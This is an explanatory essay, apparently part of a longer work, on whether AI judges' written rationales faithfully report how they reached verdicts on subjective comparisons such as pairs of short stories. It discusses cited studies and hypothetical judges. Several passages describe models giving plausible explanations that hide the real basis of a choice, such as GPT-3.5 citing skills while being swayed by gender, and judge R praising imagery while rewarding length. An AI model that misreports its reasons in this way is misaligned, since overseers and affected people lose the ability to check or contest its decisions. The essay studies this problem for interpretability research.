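# Faithfulness and plausibility of AI judges' rationales when no verdict is objectively correct

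## AI judges, their rationales, and preferences without a correct answer

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates texts, usually by picking the better of two responses to the same request. This pick is its verdict. Many judges also write out their reasons, called a rationale, before or after giving the verdict. Developers use judges to compare and train language models because human readers are slow and expensive.

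Someone can check an AI judge's verdict on two solutions to an equation. When the judge compares two short stories, there is often no correct answer to check the verdict against, but it still gives reasons. People can evaluate those reasons in at least two ways. Researchers call them faithful if they describe how the judge actually reached its verdict, and plausible if they convince a reader. People disagree about whether it still makes sense to ask about faithfulness when no verdict could have been correct.

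### Two stories and a judge

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used 60 pairs of short stories written by language models, each pair from the same premise. Seven students of English and psychology, trained for the task, chose between the stories without knowing which model had written which. They split four to three on one pair, in favour of story A. One reader who chose A found it much more engaging because it depicted the stages of life in a straightforward way, and another called story B convoluted. A reader who chose B thought it went deeper into the character of its humble god and made the death of a worshipper more profound.

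Suppose a judge compares the same two stories using one of the prompts printed in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of story pairs for testing judges. The prompt lists imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight as things to compare, then asks for a brief comparison under the heading "Reasoning", followed by a letter under the heading "Preferred". The judge picks story B and writes that B has the more fully drawn god and the more affecting death.

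An AI judge can reach a verdict without writing a rationale. The judges in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), for example, give no reasons. The prompt shows them two stories and stops mid-sentence, just before the label of the more creative one, and the researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to each label. They show every pair in both orders and average the results to cancel out any consistent bias toward one position. When a judge does write a rationale, how it relates to the verdict has to be investigated.

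### Why verdicts become rewards, and why developers want reasons

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce many answers, giving each a numerical reward, and adjusting the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can often assign the reward by checking the answer. Writing has no standardized solutions and is inherently subjective, as *StoryAlign* (2026) notes, so software can't check it this way and a judge assigns the reward instead.

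*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes one way of doing this. The model in training writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the method sorts them randomly into pairs. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The method rewards winning responses, giving the shortest winner the largest reward, and excludes tied responses from training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own language model, describes a variant in which the judge compares each response with one fixed reference text and outputs its confidence that the response would win. With either method, if story B beats story A, the model that wrote them will write more like B, so readers will get more of whatever made the judge prefer it.

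Some reward models produce no words. A Bradley–Terry model gives each text a score *r*. When people preferred text A to text B, training increases σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A generative reward model is a judge trained to write a rationale and a verdict, and the verdict serves as the reward for another model.

One reason to have AI judges write rationales is the hope of more accurate verdicts, but results on stories have been discouraging. Fein and colleagues trained a judge that gave only a letter, and it agreed with human preferences on 78% of pairs. When they trained judges to write reasons first, agreement fell to 72%. *UniCreative* (2026) gives another reason, which is that a judge that writes out criteria suited to the particular request should be harder for the model in training to exploit.

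The most important reason here for having AI judges write rationales is to let people inspect their reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, value generative reward models for this reason, since these models give a rationale before the verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that inspection matters more in tasks without checkable answers. Both assume that the rationale is something like a record of how the judge reached its verdict. Yet most training of these judges rewards verdicts that match the human label and ignores what the rationale says (verdict-only training).

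### What it can mean to have no correct answer

Someone who thinks that neither A nor B is the correct choice may have any of three quite different claims in mind.

The boldest view is that there is no fact of the matter, because the stories differ in so many ways that the question of which is better has no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) allows that we may think so when we compare two very different things, but not that we always think so. Following Kant, it holds that a person who calls something beautiful claims to be correct and expects others to agree, and that someone who never aims at a right answer is not making a judgment of taste. So nobody should assume that every pair of stories lacks a better one. On three of the 60 pairs all seven readers chose the same story, and on one of those three the study's AI judge chose the other. That choice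 needs more justification than choosing either story in a pair that split the readers four to three.

A milder claim is that the answer is relative to a person or a group. "Story B is better" is then incomplete without a phrase such as "for readers who care more about character than about clarity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* describes the missing piece as a hidden parameter, so that "A is P" is short for "A is P in relation to C". Once C is specified, the claim can be plainly true or false. Half of the prompts that Fein and colleagues tried specify it by asking which story would receive more upvotes from the community on Reddit, the discussion site that the stories came from. That question has a correct answer, though a person could know it and still wonder which story was better.

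Some evidence suggests that story preferences are relative in this way. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* the readers also chose between the stories on five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, the power to provoke emotion, and narrative complexity. The researchers then estimated how strongly each quality predicted each reader's overall choice. Two readers relied heavily on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to a broad range of qualities. Six of the seven were fairly self-consistent, since their overall choices matched their choices on at least one quality well above chance. But readers agreed with each other on the overall choice only 51.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They seem more likely to have applied different standards than to have applied one standard carelessly. However, there were only seven readers,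 all students, and they could not declare a tie, so some of their preferences may have been indifference. Someone who believes there are correct answers could also argue that some readers gave the qualities the wrong weights.

The remaining claim is that no one can establish which story is better, even if one of them is. Informed readers disagree, and rereading and argument don't settle the matter. Some relativists call such disagreement faultless and conclude that both sides may be right. Their opponents answer that disagreeing with someone means finding fault with their view, so at least one side must be mistaken. People who build and test AI judges don't have to resolve this dispute. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when ambiguity or principled disagreement leaves it with more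 than one "correct" rating, and they regard such tasks as very common.

A vote of four to three is compatible with all of these claims, and a judge's firmness does not help to decide between them either. The AI judge in the psychological-depth study was an ensemble of language models that scored each story on the five qualities. In 59 of the 60 pairs it favoured the story by the "reasoning" model, whose training had emphasized working through problems before answering. Only 55.2% of the human votes went the same way, so the judge's near-unanimity did not reflect a similar consensus among people.

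### What "accuracy" measures

Researchers often report the accuracy of AI judges on creative writing. These figures are meaningful as long as readers remember that accuracy here means matching a recorded human label.

LitBench bases its preference labels on Reddit upvotes. Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least ten upvotes, discarded pairs with a small gap in votes, and balanced the pairs for length. They also required the more popular story to have been posted later, so that it had not won merely by being visible for longer. These precautions make the label a better record of what Reddit users liked, but not of which story was better, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes may reflect social motives as well as taste. The creative-writing pairs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) use professional evaluators instead, and include a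 pair only if at least two of three annotators agree on the preference.

This kind of selection removes many of the awkward cases before any judge sees them. Wang and colleagues had three annotators look at each of 350 creative-writing samples and discarded those on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. A judge's score on the remaining samples is weak evidence of how it handles pairs like the humble-god stories.

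If that pair did enter a test, its label would be A, by one vote, and the judge that picked B would be scored as wrong. If one reader had switched sides, the same judge with the same rationale would have been scored as right. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* describes a majority vote under near-chance agreement as a fragile artifact of the particular readers.

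The choice of label can also change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared the usual practice, in which each rater must pick one option, with an approach that accounts for raters who find several options reasonable. They used five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge chosen under the usual practice performed 34% worse than the one chosen under their approach. Although judging toxicity differs from judging literary merit, a forced choice between two stories also hides whether a rater found both choices reasonable.

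### Faithful, plausible, sound

Researchers now mostly start from the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on how to evaluate explanations of what language-processing systems do. It defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) applied both terms to the explanations that language models write of their own answers, and a judge's rationale is an explanation of that kind.

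Either faithfulness or plausibility can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions. It learns what a good explanation sounds like, but its output may have nothing to do with how the model decided. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a court relies on software that predicts reoffending and believes the accompanying explanation.

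Suppose the judge of the humble-god stories chose B because its sentences were shorter. In the psychological-depth study, the AI judge did give stories with shorter sentences higher scores on most qualities, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and engagement, although sentence length could not explain all of its preferences. The rationale about the god's character would then be plausible but unfaithful. "I picked B because its sentences are shorter" would be faithful but implausible, because hardly anyone would accept it as a reason for preferring a story.

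Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation loses something by simplifying the process it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is instead of passing or failing it. A reader can rate a rationale's plausibility from the rationale and the stories alone, but assessing its faithfulness requires evidence about what went on in the judge.

Soundness is different from faithfulness and plausibility, though easily confused with them. A rationale is sound if what it states about the texts is true and supports the verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) notes that a correct verdict does not guarantee a sound justification, and proposes a method that grades rationales for validity and consistency with the verdict. The method can therefore rank one rationale above another when both end in the same correct verdict.

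If nobody dies in story B and the judge misread it, the judge's rationale is unsound. The rationale may still be entirely faithful if the misreading led to the verdict, and a reader who hasn't opened story B may well find it convincing. Agarwal and colleagues warn about explanations that persuade people but rest on false claims. A rationale can also be unsound if its statements are true but support the other verdict. One of the seven student readers chose story A of another pair while commenting that A was predictable and that B felt more authentic to human psychology. This may have been a recording error, or the reader may have liked A for a reason they didn't write down.

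When there is no correct verdict, a rationale's soundness can still be partly checked. Whether a worshipper dies in story B is a matter of fact, even if there is no fact about whether the death makes it the better story. It is less clear how faithfulness and plausibility apply. If neither story was the correct choice, does it make sense to ask whether the judge's rationale for B is faithful? If readers find the rationale convincing, can that substitute for knowing how the judge decided? And when developers train judges to write rationales, does the training reward faithfulness or plausibility?

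## The view that a rationale reports how the judge decided

Suppose the judge of the humble-god stories writes that it picked B because B has the more fully drawn god. A reader can take this as a report about the judge, namely that the portrayal of the god is what led it to choose B. On that reading, it makes sense to ask whether the rationale is faithful even if neither story was the correct choice. The argument has four steps:

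1. A rationale claims that certain features of the texts moved the judge to its verdict.
2. That claim is true or false of the judge.
3. Its truth does not depend on whether the verdict was correct.
4. So the claim is still true or false when no verdict could have been correct.

The first step can be disputed, because "B has the more fully drawn god" mentions only the story. That remark becomes a claim about the judge when the judge adds "because" or presents it as the reasoning behind a choice. Someone who thinks the judge is only arguing for B will reject this step. The second step assumes that the judge has a reasonably stable way of deciding, which some researchers doubt.

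The third step is the easiest to defend. A judge that prefers a broken proof to a valid one still does so for some reason, and a developer who wants to repair the judge needs to know the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people should be able to interpret incorrect predictions "just the same as correct ones". They therefore advise researchers not to use human-provided correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, since those answers bring in people's beliefs about what the model should have done. They also exclude human ratings of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could tell from reading an explanation that it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. A test that follows this advice never uses a correct answer, so it works the same way when no correct answer exists.

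If a judge's written working on an equation contains a mistake but its answer is right, the working probably didn't produce the answer. This kind of evidence isn't available when a judge compares two short stories, because no verdict is objectively correct.

### Judges P, Q and R

Suppose everyone agrees that, in a new pair of stories, story A scores 2 points higher than story B on imagery, 1 point lower on plot and 1 point higher on length. Three judges each multiply these differences by their own weights and add up the results. Each judge picks A if its total is positive and B if it is negative.

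| Judge | Weights on imagery, plot, length | Total | Verdict | Rationale | Total if imagery were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 1, 0 | 6 − 1 + 0 = +5 | A | "A has the better imagery" | −1 (picks B) |
| Q | 1, 4, 0 | 2 − 4 + 0 = −2 | B | "B has the better plot" | −4 (picks B) |
| R | 0, 1, 3 | 0 − 1 + 3 = +2 | A | "A has the better imagery" | +2 (picks A) |

P and Q disagree about which story is better, but both give faithful rationales. P chose A because of its imagery, and Q chose B because of its plot. We can call both rationales faithful without deciding whether imagery matters more than plot.

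R is unfaithful because imagery has no effect on its choice, but it gives the same verdict as P in the same words. Its rationale is also sound, since A does have the better imagery and better imagery is a reason to pick A. Readers would probably find the rationale as convincing as P's. Its only fault is that it misdescribes how R chose.

Now suppose there is a correct choice after all, and it is B. Then Q is right and P is wrong, but P's rationale still accurately describes how P decided. If the correct choice is A, R is right, but its rationale is still unfaithful.

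The last column of the table shows how someone could tell that R's rationale misreports its decision without knowing which story is better. They rewrite A so that its imagery is no better than B's, leave its plot and length alone, and ask the judges again. P switches to B, as its rationale suggests it would, but R stays with A. If they instead cut A to the length of B, R's total falls to −1 and it switches, so length decided its original verdict. Q passes the corresponding test for plot, because it switches to A when the two plots are equally good. Each test compares a judge's original verdict with its verdict on an edited pair.

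The difference between P and R matters in practice if a developer uses the judge's verdicts as rewards to train a model. Someone who reads R's rationales will expect the model to write more vivid stories, but it will write longer ones. Faithfulness may even matter more when there is no correct verdict. If "A is better" is only true relative to some standard, readers can learn from P's rationale which standard P applied, but R's rationale gives them the wrong one.

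The removal test can go wrong when a judge has more than one sufficient reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes this problem in systems that apply fixed rules. For example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explains that the family's assets are too high, but if the family reduces them and applies again, it is refused again. In six of the seven systems Arunkumar examined, at least 95% of refusals with two or more reasons could not have been reversed by fixing just one.

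A judge can be in the same position. Suppose judge S has weights of 3, 1 and 3, which give a total of +8 for A. S says that A has the better imagery, and this is a large part of why it picked A. Without the imagery difference, the total is +2 and S still picks A, as R does. But S's total fell by 6 points, while R's did not change. A tester should therefore check how much the judge's confidence shifts as well as whether the verdict changes.

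### Real judges with different weights

Real judges seem to differ as P and Q do. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 language models to choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs, most of them answers to users' requests. They separately asked each model which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. They excluded two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses, leaving 19. When two of these judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, the 19 judges split eight to eleven over two home-workout plans. All of them found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found plan A more insightful.

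The judges' priorities explain part of the remaining disagreement. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to each judge's verdicts, using much the same arithmetic as in the table. These revealed weights measure how much each attribute counts in the judge's choices. They were stable for any one judge, with a reliability above 0.9 when the researchers split the data in half, but they differed between judges. One model gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another put empathy above correctness. Some judges also disagreed about the attributes of the responses themselves, since judges that picked different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time about which response was more factually accurate.

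Judge R has real counterparts too. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. The candidates were an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. These descriptions do not settle who was more qualified. The model picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations often cited the candidates' traits, skills and ages, but never their gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model picked the other candidate, who was now the woman, in 70% of trials.

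Matton and colleagues turn this kind of test into a measure. For each concept in a question, they estimate how much changing or removing it shifts the model's answers, and how often the model cites it in its explanations. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two. In one of their questions, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the model has to say who is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, explaining that the men's actions were ambiguous and never mentioning wealth. When the researchers deleted the information about wealth, the model often named the man who was asking for help, although the actions were just as ambiguous as before. The models in this study are now old, so their scores are little guide to current judges, but the method would work just as well on newer models.

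### Revealed and stated weights

A real judge is harder to check than P, Q or R because nobody knows its weights in advance. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) avoided this problem in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* by training models to have chosen preferences, using a set-up that Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) devised in *Self-Interpretability*.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between things of one kind. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines. The options differ on five attributes, such as noise and price, and a character's preferences are random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The researchers score an option for a character by putting each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying it by its weight and adding up the results. The character always chooses the option with the higher score. Because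 the weights are random, a character is as likely to prefer noisy washing machines as quiet ones, so a model cannot report the weights accurately by guessing what most people want.

The researchers then trained language models from the Qwen3 family to make these choices. The training examples showed which option the character chose, but never the weights. Afterwards the researchers had three sets of weights to compare for each character:

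- The target weights, *p*, are the random ones that the researchers assigned.
- The revealed weights, *p̂*, are those that best predict the model's own choices. The researchers gave the model 16 decisions, recorded the probability it assigned to each option, and fitted the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a choice between two options.
- The stated weights, *p̃*, are those that the model reports. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to rate from −100 to 100 how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and they averaged its answers over 24 prompts.

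Because the choices and the reports came from separate conversations, the model couldn't work out its weights by looking back at what it had chosen. The researchers defined two measures:

decision performance = corr(*p̂*, *p*)

faithfulness = corr(*p̂*, *p̃*)

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of weights rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The formula for faithfulness does not include the target weights, so if a model learned Samsa's preferences wrongly and then accurately reported the preferences it was using, it would have poor decision performance and perfect faithfulness. The third step of the argument is therefore built into the measurement.

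The main result compares two checkpoints (saved versions) of one 32-billion-parameter model. At checkpoint 1000, its decision performance was 0.82 and its faithfulness was 0.25. It mostly chose as the characters would have chosen, but the weights it reported had little to do with how it was choosing. By checkpoint 3000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Someone who looked only at its choices would have seen a modest improvement and had no reason to suspect that its reports had become much more accurate.

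This change did not happen in every model. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to choose well but ended up with negative faithfulness, meaning their stated weights tended to run opposite to their revealed ones. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation. In a second family, Gemma 4, some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model became highly faithful without the delay. The delay in the Qwen model also depended on how the researchers questioned it. When they let it reason in words before answering, its faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout, though they tried this on only one training run. This result is mildly encouraging for judges that write before they choose.

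Models with more than 0.6 billion parameters were also somewhat faithful before this training. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that these models use common sense both to choose and to describe their choices. If so, an AI judge with conventional taste in stories could describe itself fairly accurately just by repeating what people usually say makes a story good.

### Accurate by luck, or because it is true

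A judge like that would be faithful but not grounded. Researchers call a self-report grounded if it arises from the process it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. His example of a report that fails this condition is a model correctly calling itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to say so, without examining its own architecture. Atkinson and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

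Suppose that judge P praises the imagery of whichever story it picks, because reviewers in its training data often did so. Its rationale for the pair in the table is faithful, because imagery did decide that verdict. If further training changed P's weights to those of R, P would still praise imagery in the same words, but its rationales would be false. A developer who had checked P's rationales before this training would have no warning that they had become false.

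Grounding is difficult to establish, even for someone who can retrain the model. The obvious method is to change how the model decides and see whether its report changes too. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the same training may separately give the model a new preference and teach it to describe itself as having that preference. The report would then change in the right way without depending on the preference. They compare this to a person who has read that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and who correctly guesses that they do this too. That person knows something true about their own thinking but has not noticed it happening. They expect such stored knowledge to fail more often in unfamiliar situations.

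Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding inside the model. For each of 32 new characters, they trained two adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters added to a model. One was added to the checkpoint from step 1000 and the other to the checkpoint from step 3000. Both models in each pair chose well, but faithfulness was below 0.3 for the one built on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for the one built on the late checkpoint. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to making decisions and how much it contributed to reporting weights. They then measured how similar these two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

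The average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In both groups, reporting relied most on layer 38 of the 64 layers that process text in sequence. Deciding also relied most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing machinery for putting things into words to use it. In a further experiment that fits this idea, a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences did much better when the researchers let training alter only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

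These similarity scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested them by intervention. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task was restored. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that the faithful models used much of the same machinery to decide and to report.

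It does not show that any particular report is grounded, because the scores of the two groups overlap and some faithful models scored low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences accurately by some unrelated route. Within a single model, similarity scores tended to be higher for the characters whose preferences it reported more faithfully, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

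Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard for introspection. They note that accurate reports of trained preferences, as in the work of Plunkett and colleagues, may come from stored self-knowledge instead of from monitoring a decision as it happens. They require a model to represent its own internal states as such, and they think current evidence does not show that models do this. Shared machinery would not show it either, because one stored preference could influence both the choice and the report without anything in the model tracking the choice. But the argument that faithfulness is coherent doesn't need introspection in this strong sense, because what R says about imagery is false of R whether or not R can monitor itself.

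### From five weights to a paragraph about a story

The experiment by Atkinson and colleagues shows that researchers can measure faithfulness without asking whether a choice was correct. But the experiment is still quite different from having a judge write about the death of a worshipper.

For one thing, they gave their models linear preferences, in which each attribute adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others. Cao and colleagues found that weights of this kind predicted only about 82% of the verdicts of the real judges they studied, and they warn that these judges may weigh attributes differently from one request to the next or combine them in more complicated ways. Imagery might affect a judge's verdicts only when a story's plot makes sense, for example, in which case the judge would have no single weight for imagery to report. Imagery could still have decided a particular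 verdict, but a test that compares two lists of weights would not reliably detect this.

The reports were also numerical, so a researcher can compare a reported weight of −70 for noise directly with the revealed weight. When a judge writes that the worshipper's death is "more affecting", someone has to decide which attribute this refers to and how much it is supposed to have counted. Prose can also be incomplete. P doesn't mention the plot, which counted against its choice, so a strict reader might call its rationale incomplete. Matton and colleagues use another language model to identify which concepts each explanation cites as influences. This makes the method usable on ordinary rationales, but it adds a step that can go wrong.

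The most serious gap is between describing general preferences and explaining one verdict. The prompts showed the model a particular pair of options and asked how it had weighted the attributes in that decision. But the researchers averaged the answers and compared them with weights fitted to many decisions, so they tested the model's knowledge of its general preferences. A judge can describe those correctly and still be wrong about why it reached a particular verdict. For example, if two stories have equally good imagery and P picks story B because it has the better plot, P can still say faithfully that imagery matters most to it in general, but it would be false for P to say that it picked B for its imagery.

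A reader also cannot infer the reason for a verdict from the verdict alone. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes rather than a university earlier in the alphabet, but the choice fits both explanations. Two stories differ in far more ways than two universities on a list. To find out which difference mattered, a researcher has to change one of those differences and ask the judge again.

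A researcher can change a washing machine's noise level without changing its price, but it is hard to remove the imagery from a story without changing anything else. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change independently of the others, but acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Removing the imagery from the worshipper's death would probably also shorten the scene and make it less moving. If the judge then switches to the other story, any of those changes could be the reason.

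## The view that a rationale is a justification for its readers

Few people who read a judge's rationale will rewrite a story to find out what decided the verdict, and some would say they don't need to. On this view, when the judge of the humble-god stories writes that B has the more fully drawn god, its rationale is an argument for B, not a report of how it reached the verdict. Readers should ask whether this is a good reason to prefer B, and they can answer by reading the stories.

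### Two senses of "reason"

The word "reason" can mean either something that favours an act or something for which a person does it, a distinction drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). A finance minister may introduce a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce childhood obesity, which is also a good reason to have the tax. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The effect on obesity still favours the tax, even though it did not motivate her.

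Judge R, which praised story A's imagery but chose A for its length, resembles the corrupt minister. Better imagery favours A even though it isn't why R chose A. A justification only has to give reasons that favour the verdict, but a faithful rationale has to give the reasons that led to it. The encyclopedia also describes reasons that explain an act without favouring it or guiding the person who acts. Length may be such a reason for R if R picks longer stories without treating length as a merit.

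A justification doesn't require a correct verdict. The encyclopedia gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. If neither reason outweighs the other, a person may tell the joke but doesn't have to. Similarly, the depth of the god might favour story B and the clarity of the plot might favour story A, with neither reason outweighing the other. A judge may then pick either story, and a rationale for B can show that B was a reasonable choice without showing that A was a mistake.

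Most philosophers hold that only facts can count in favour of an act, so a careful defender of the view that a rationale is a justification for its readers wants rationales to be sound as well as plausible.

### What readers can do with a justification

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein offers some of the best support for treating a rationale as a justification when no verdict is objectively correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Aesthetics*, he considered a person who feels that a door is too low for the building's façade. He thought it would be misleading to say that this person has a feeling of discomfort and also knows its cause. He held that people puzzled by an aesthetic impression are not looking for a causal explanation, and that statistics about how others react would not help them.

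Schroeder (2020), in *The Emergence of Wittgenstein's Views on Aesthetics in the 1933 Lectures*, sets out several of Wittgenstein's arguments. One is that discussions of art concern the work's features, not the feelings of the people discussing it. Another is that nobody can feel causation, so a critic would need a series of experiments to establish which feature caused a feeling. Critics don't run these experiments, and nobody objects. When a critic remarks on how fully an author has drawn a god, readers go back to the story to see whether they agree. Readers could check a judge's rationale in the same way, and how the judge reached its verdict would then be irrelevant.

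But Wittgenstein's remarks don't make the critic's own response irrelevant. Schroeder also reports him as holding that the question in aesthetics is why you like something, which is partly a question about you. If a critic praised the portrayal of the god and later admitted that she had liked only the book's length, her readers would feel misled, even if the god was as well drawn as she claimed.

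A second argument concerns people who receive an unfavourable verdict. Article 22 of the European Union's data-protection law requires organisations to protect people's right to contest automated decisions about them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which examines how explanations help people contest such decisions, notes that some scholars derive a right to explanation from this article. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), giving reasons in law makes decision-makers take more care, helps people prepare a rebuttal, and leaves a record for later review.

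If a writer loses a contest and reads that the winning story goes deeper into its main character, she can weigh the point, dispute it or revise her story. She would learn nothing about her story's merits from being told only that the judge prefers short sentences. People say they want explanations for similar purposes. In the interviews reported in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one participant thought that job applicants could use comments on specific parts of their CVs to improve them. Full details of how a system works might be less useful. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* discusses critics who doubt that most people could understand the logic of an algorithmic decision well enough to use it.

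This argument is good for a writer who wants to improve her story, but much weaker for one who wants to overturn the verdict. R wrote that story A had the better imagery, so suppose the writer of story B revises it until its imagery is just as good. R still picks A because A is still longer, and her revision has addressed a reason that had no influence on the decision. If she had known that R rewards length, she would have had strong grounds for an appeal, because length is an arbitrary reason to prefer a story.

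*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that an apparently rational basis can discourage people from contesting an unjustifiable decision. Some people want to know how a decision was made even if they don't plan to contest it. Another participant in the interviews was "100% okay with whatever result it is" but wanted someone to explain the process behind it.

### How researchers measure plausibility

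The simplest way to measure plausibility is to ask people how convincing they find an explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness, and that their results depend on each user's knowledge and biases. Plausibility can also be one criterion among several in a rating scheme. The rubric for explanations in *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) lets evaluators mark down a justification if they find its evidence implausible. The paper does not set out to test whether explanations are true, and it mentions the worry that rewarding plausibility may encourage deception.

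Researchers can also measure how much an explanation overlaps with the reasons people give. In some studies, a model highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer, and researchers compare them with the words people highlighted. For a story, they could compare the rationale with readers' comments. A judge that praised the god's character and the worshipper's death would match one of the readers who preferred B, even if it had picked B for its short sentences.

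*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested three fairly small models on one objective task and one subjective task. The models explained their own answers by extracting parts of the text. These extracts agreed closely with human assessments but did not always describe the models' decisions fully and accurately.

To measure persuasion, a researcher could ask readers to choose between two stories, show them the rationale, and see how many change their minds. A related test is whether explanations help people do a task better. Jacovi and Goldberg explain why success on this test would not establish faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users do better because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights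 never show how the system decided.

None of these methods requires access to the judge. This makes them cheap, and it may help to explain why most evaluations of models' self-explanations focus on plausibility, as Agarwal and colleagues observe. It also sets a strict limit on what the methods can detect. Any score that someone computes only from the stories *x*, the verdict *v* and the rationale *e* has the form

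score = *s*(*x*, *v*, *e*)

Judges P and R must therefore get the same score, because they gave the same verdict on the same stories in the same words. Only P's rationale is faithful, but the formula leaves out the weights that distinguish the two judges. Using better raters, or more of them, would not help.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the more general point that a proper check on an explanation must be able to refute it. It cites earlier work on methods that give the same explanation of a model even after researchers replace its weights with random ones, so those methods cannot be explaining anything about the model. Plausibility ratings fail a similar test, because no reader's rating would change if someone secretly replaced P with R after P had written its rationale.

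The limit applies when readers rate rationales one at a time. Someone who collects many of R's verdicts may notice that R keeps picking the longer story, even when the shorter one has better imagery. But this person is now studying R's behaviour, as researchers do to estimate revealed weights, rather than relying on how convincing each rationale is.

Plausibility ratings could still be a useful clue if judges that write convincing rationales also tend to write faithful ones, but checking this would require an independent test of faithfulness. Defenders of plausibility may answer that those tests are imperfect too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. This is a good reason to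 use several tests, but not to prefer plausibility ratings, which cannot distinguish P from R at all.

### Explanations of denied requests

In the November 2026 study that included the family refused public housing, Arunkumar had an exact way to check what such ratings miss. Three language models each rated 2,800 explanations of refusals. They saw the details of each case and scored from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were correct. The raters gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5.

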